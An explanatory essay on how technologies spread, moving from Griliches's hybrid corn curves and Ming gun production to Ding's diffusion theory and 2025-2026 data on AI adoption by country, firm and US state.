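In 1700, N in Kremer's equation was several times larger for Britain than for Japan, although Great Britain had about seven million people and Japan had nearly 30 million. A British engineer could read, visit or hire people from all over Europe, which had about 120 million inhabitants, while Japan's government allowed only limited foreign trade. Uniting a region under one government raises N only if the old borders were keeping people apart.

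The evidence that connected population affects how soon states adopt a technology is fairly good, though it is stronger for complete isolation than for small differences in contact. The evidence that state size matters is weak, except where a technology has a fixed cost that small states can't afford, as with aircraft carriers and training frontier AI models.

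## How technology spreads inside a large unified state

Farmers in Iowa were planting hybrid corn in commercial quantities by about 1936, but farmers in Georgia did not do so until about 1948, even though no tariffs or national border separated the two states. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) set out to explain such delays, and economists still use his method to describe how a technology spreads among people who can choose whether to adopt it.

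### Griliches's S-shaped curve

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred strains, which are feeble on their own but can produce vigorous offspring. In almost every region, the share of corn land under hybrids rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a final level. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each region's figures:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids, and t is the number of years since 1940. K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. The slope, b, sets how fast use climbs, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. Since the curve never reaches zero, Griliches dated each region's start, or origin, to when hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling, which happens at t = (−2.2 − a)/b.

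On a logistic curve, adoption grows by bP(1 − P/K) a year, where P is the current share, K is the ceiling and b sets the speed. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling. In Iowa, b was 1.02 and K was 100%, so hybrid corn's share of corn land grew by about 9 percentage points a year when it was at 10% or 90%, and by more than 25 points a year at 50%. The fitted curve gives Iowa a share of 5% in 1935 and 90% in 1940, and the recorded shares were 6% and 90%.

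| State | Origin | Slope (b) | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 years | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 6.4 years | 91% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 years | 90% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 years | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 years | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 years | 80% |

Southern farmers started planting hybrid corn later, switched more slowly and ended with hybrids on a smaller share of their corn land. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explains the slower switch and the smaller final share mainly by profit. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere. At 15%, a farmer who had harvested 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 bushels an acre, while one who had harvested 20 gained only three. Farmers also switched faster where they had more acres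 of corn. In the dry west of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids settled at 30 to 60% of the corn land, because on poor soil the better seed might not repay its price.

Griliches admits that profit is hard to separate from other causes, because American farmers with poor corn land were usually poor and had less schooling. His formula also doesn't explain why use grows. He later wrote that time in his curve was essentially exogenous, meaning that use rises as the years pass regardless of what farmers think.

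### Why Georgia started twelve years after Iowa

Georgia's farmers couldn't plant good hybrids in 1936 because nobody had bred any for the state. Each hybrid suits a particular climate, so breeders had to repeat much of the work for each region. Hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south because places at the same latitude have growing seasons of similar length.

In Connecticut in 1918, the breeder Donald Jones worked out a practical way to produce hybrid corn seed, but the business took off in Iowa, where there were far more buyers. Executives of the big seed firms told Griliches in interviews that they chose which areas to enter largely by the density of corn land. In the Corn Belt, salesmen calling at farms sold almost 90% of the seed. Southern corn plots were too small and scattered to pay for such visits, so southern farmers had to buy their seed at a store.

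Public research somewhat changed the order in which areas got hybrids, and farmers under the same national government did not have equal access to them. State experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began breeding early, and farmers there got hybrids sooner than market size would suggest. Stations in the Southeast produced little of importance until the mid-1940s, and Griliches adds that private seed companies met obstacles there.

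The federal government sped up research on hybrid corn. In 1925 the Department of Agriculture and the Corn Belt experiment stations began a joint breeding programme and freely exchanged strains and results. Independent countries might have kept their strains from one another. But the federal government didn't order farmers to plant hybrids, and each farmer could test the seed on a small part of his land before planting it on the rest.

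### The Ming court's foreign guns

A government can move faster when it is the customer. In 1521 and 1522 Ming fleets fought Portuguese ships near Canton and captured some of their breech-loading guns. Crews filled several removable chambers in advance and swapped them between shots, so the guns could fire in quick succession. A local official also persuaded Chinese men who worked on Portuguese ships to explain how to make the guns.

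The Ming government's collected statutes record that the court had 32 large copies made in 1523 and sent them to the frontiers for trials. In 1528 it ordered 4,000 of a smaller standard size for camps and forts. Six years after the capture, an empire of perhaps 100 million people or more was mass-producing a foreign weapon. Andrade attributes this eagerness to the threat from better-armed enemies, but the court also needed a central treasury and arsenals to produce thousands of guns.

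The comparison with corn makes the Ming court look slightly better at spreading technology than it was, because guns, unlike corn, work in any climate. The statutes also record production and delivery, not use, so a garrison could have left its new guns in a storeroom.

The court handled the heavier European cannon of the next century less well. In the 1620s Xu Guangqi, a senior official and Christian convert, pressed for Portuguese guns and instructors from Macao to fight the Manchus, and in 1626 such guns helped hold the fortress of Ningyuan. In 1630 a larger contingent from Macao was heading north when opponents at court persuaded the emperor to turn most of it back. Much of the remaining expertise was at one garrison, Dengzhou. Its troops mutinied in 1632, and the following year their leaders defected to the Manchus with guns and trained gunners.

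One decision can still hold up a technology across a whole country. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT for about four weeks, while people elsewhere in the European Union kept using it. China's government blocks ChatGPT and requires companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. The Chinese rule affected 1.4 billion people, compared with 59 million for the Italian order. Once approved, though, a Chinese company could serve the entire country in one language.

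### Ding's theory of economic diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied military electrification with Dafoe, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a great power takes the lead by getting a general-purpose technology into use across its whole economy. This depends more on having many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors. Many scholars had held that a country rises by dominating a fast-growing new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals.

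Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. He told Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because its many skilled machinists put iron machinery into one trade after another. Between 1870 and 1914 Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread the manufacture of interchangeable parts from sewing machines to bicycles, using engineers trained in practical courses at universities across the country. In the 1980s Japan won large shares of the consumer electronics market. It reached about 90% of American productivity and then stalled, which Ding links to slow adoption of computers and a shortage of software engineers.

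Ding also uses the Soviet Union to show the limits of command. The country trained many scientists and launched the first satellite, and its planners could concentrate people on a single mission, but they couldn't get computers into general use. He cites a 1969 CIA assessment that the Soviet economy lacked the quick, almost biological processes by which new methods spread elsewhere. Making guns for the Ming court was a comparable mission, since one buyer wanted one product.

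*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of short essays reviewing Ding's book. Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but doubts its use for policy. He argues that Ding offers no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance, so a government might build its schools and institutions around AI and then find that green energy mattered more. If the benefits take decades to appear, few politicians will have reason to pay for them. Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics, including resistance from those who stand to lose.

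In his reply, Ding accepts that the politics needs more study. He suggests that policies to spread a technology widely have weak support because each beneficiary gains little, whereas firms in a favoured industry know exactly what they stand to gain. He also raises the possibility that decentralised education systems may respond better to new demands for skills, but leaves this as a question for research.

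David Kang, another contributor, thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had too few people. He says Japan had a third of the American population, but in 1990 it had about half. Ding points out that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, compared with roughly 65% for China's today by his figures. Population alone doesn't explain why Japan stopped gaining on the United States. Japan's fiscal and monetary policies also contributed, as Ding told Schneider, and with so few cases it is hard to tell how much of the stall was due to computers.

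Ding considers China weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. In a 2023 paper he sorted the components of a global innovation index into measures of invention and measures of diffusion, and China ranked about 30 places lower on average for diffusion. In his book he points to a shortage of software engineering skills and to low use of digital technology by Chinese companies, and concludes that the United States is currently better placed to spread AI through its economy.

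### How many people use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) provides the widest count of AI users, though Microsoft sells AI products and has an interest in showing that their use is growing. The report estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once in the period, so someone who asked a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who used one all day.

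| | Population | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 11 million | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 6 million | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| France | 69 million | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| South Korea | 52 million | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| European Union (22 of 27 members, weighted by population) | 444 million | 30% | 35% |
| United States | 340 million | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| India | 1.45 billion | 14.2% | 17.6% |
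| China | 1.4 billion | 15.4% | 16.4% |

AI use reached 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates in the second quarter of 2026, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses* reports 33.0% for the United States, which ranked 21st in the world despite having most of the leading developers.

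Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* explains that the estimates rely mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, and that consolidated data were lacking for China, Russia and Iran. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. That is more than twice Microsoft's share for the same half-year, and would put China ahead of the United States. But the Chinese government wants to show success, so the true figure may lie between the two. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft plans to cover more services in its next edition, which should raise China's rate in particular.

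Within Europe, Microsoft's figures match survey data better on average than country by country. A survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, close to the average of Microsoft's figures. But Eurostat put Denmark first in the EU at 48% and Italy near the bottom at 20%, while Microsoft put both at about 28% in the second half of the year. Microsoft only partly captures use on Apple devices, which are common in Denmark, and this may explain some of the difference. Near the bottom of Microsoft's table, 12 West African countries share the same figure in each period, presumably because Microsoft made one estimate for the region.

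Griliches's curve fits the American figures badly. If the ceiling is 100%, growth from 26.3% in early 2025 to 33.0% in spring 2026 gives a slope of about 0.3. A curve with that slope would have reached 10% in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT existed. Use must have grown much faster at first than it has since. People could try a chatbot for free within minutes, whereas a farmer had to wait a season to see whether his seed was good.

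The logistic curve does help in assessing the common claim that rich and poor countries are growing further apart in AI use. Use rose from 22.9% in early 2025 to 28.8% in spring 2026 in what Microsoft calls the Global North, and from 13.1% to 16.2% in the Global South. The gap widened from 9.8 points to 12.6, but the ratio barely moved, from 1.75 to 1.78. If two regions follow the same logistic curve a few years apart, the gap in points also grows at first and shrinks later. It is too early to tell whether the Global South is just a few years behind or will level off at a permanently lower level, like the lower intensity of use that Comin and Mestieri found in poorer countries.

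### Companies and regions

Ding's theory is about how technology is used at work, so surveys of companies test it better than counts of chatbot users. In September 2025, just under 10% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Later that autumn the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording.

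Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The two surveys don't show whether Europe or America is ahead, because Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up most American firms. Use varied widely within the EU despite its single market and common rules, from 42% of firms in Denmark to 5% in Romania.

China's targets are much higher. In August 2025 its State Council called for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't define how to measure penetration. A factory that installs one AI camera to satisfy a provincial target might count the same as one that has reorganised its production line, so meeting the targets would be weak evidence against Ding's argument.

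Use also varies a great deal inside the United States. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* contains the company's first figures by state and county. Anthropic, which also sells AI, publishes an index for its Claude models that compares each place's share of use with its share of the working-age population. In September 2025, use in Washington, DC and Utah was about 3.8 times what their working-age populations would predict, and use in California was 2.1 times. The index covers only Claude, which is popular with programmers and not sold in China.

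In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that chatbot use per person could even out across American states in two to five years. Hybrid corn only began to take hold in Georgia twelve years after it had in Iowa. Chatbots don't have to be bred for local conditions as corn did, so a shorter delay is plausible, but Anthropic was extrapolating from a few months of data.

### Whether size, income or policy fits the pattern

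Income best matches the worldwide pattern of use. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person used Claude about 0.7% more per person, so a country twice as rich would use it about 60% more. Electricity, internet connections and digital skills are scarcer in poor countries, and Microsoft attributes the gap between the Global North and South to those shortages. But income doesn't predict the ranking of richer countries well. In Microsoft's figures, Japan was at 22.5% and Kuwait at 21.1%, well below Jordan and Bulgaria, both at 29.7%.

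Of the possible explanations, size fits the data worst. The two leaders are small, but Denmark and Finland, with about six million people each, were near the American level, and Cambodia, which is small and poor, was last at 5.7%. The EU, with 27 governments, was slightly ahead of the United States. No country of more than 100 million people did better than the United States, but nearly all of them are much poorer. Small countries also tend to appear at both ends of a ranking, because a large country's figure averages its best and worst regions. Singapore is a single rich city, so Washington or San Francisco would be a fairer comparison than the whole United States.

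The effect of policy is harder to judge, because the countries with ambitious programmes differ in other ways too. The government of the Emirates wants AI agents to deliver half of federal services within two years. It plans to train 80,000 federal employees, and The National reports that 35,000 government staff in Abu Dhabi already have Microsoft's Copilot. Together these groups make up about 1% of the population, so the programmes can't directly account for a rate of AI use above 70%. They may have encouraged other people to use AI, but use was already at 59% in early 2025. Saudi Arabia, a rich neighbour whose government has also promoted AI heavily, was at 29.4%.

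Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leading countries' position to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use. Microsoft has something to gain from that conclusion. *Microsoft AI Diffusion Report highlights the UAE's continued progress in AI adoption*, a company press release on Zawya, mentions the UAE's ranking alongside Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment to the country.

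South Korea shows change over time more clearly, because its use of AI rose by more than two-fifths in about a year. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* lists the causes that Microsoft proposed. The government passed an AI law and promised $1.2 billion for AI education. A trend for turning photographs into cartoons brought in millions of new users in April 2025. OpenAI's models had also improved in Korean. On the national university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored a perfect 100.

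The language improvement is probably the most important of these, since use also rose by about a third in Japan and Thailand, which had different policies but also benefited from better models in Asian languages. Korean users in 2023 were in much the same position as Georgia's farmers in 1936, in that the technology existed but nobody had yet made a version that worked well for them.

Policy might still matter more for companies than for individuals. Singapore was second in the world for personal use, but in a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), only 24% of its AI users thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy. The global average was 26%.
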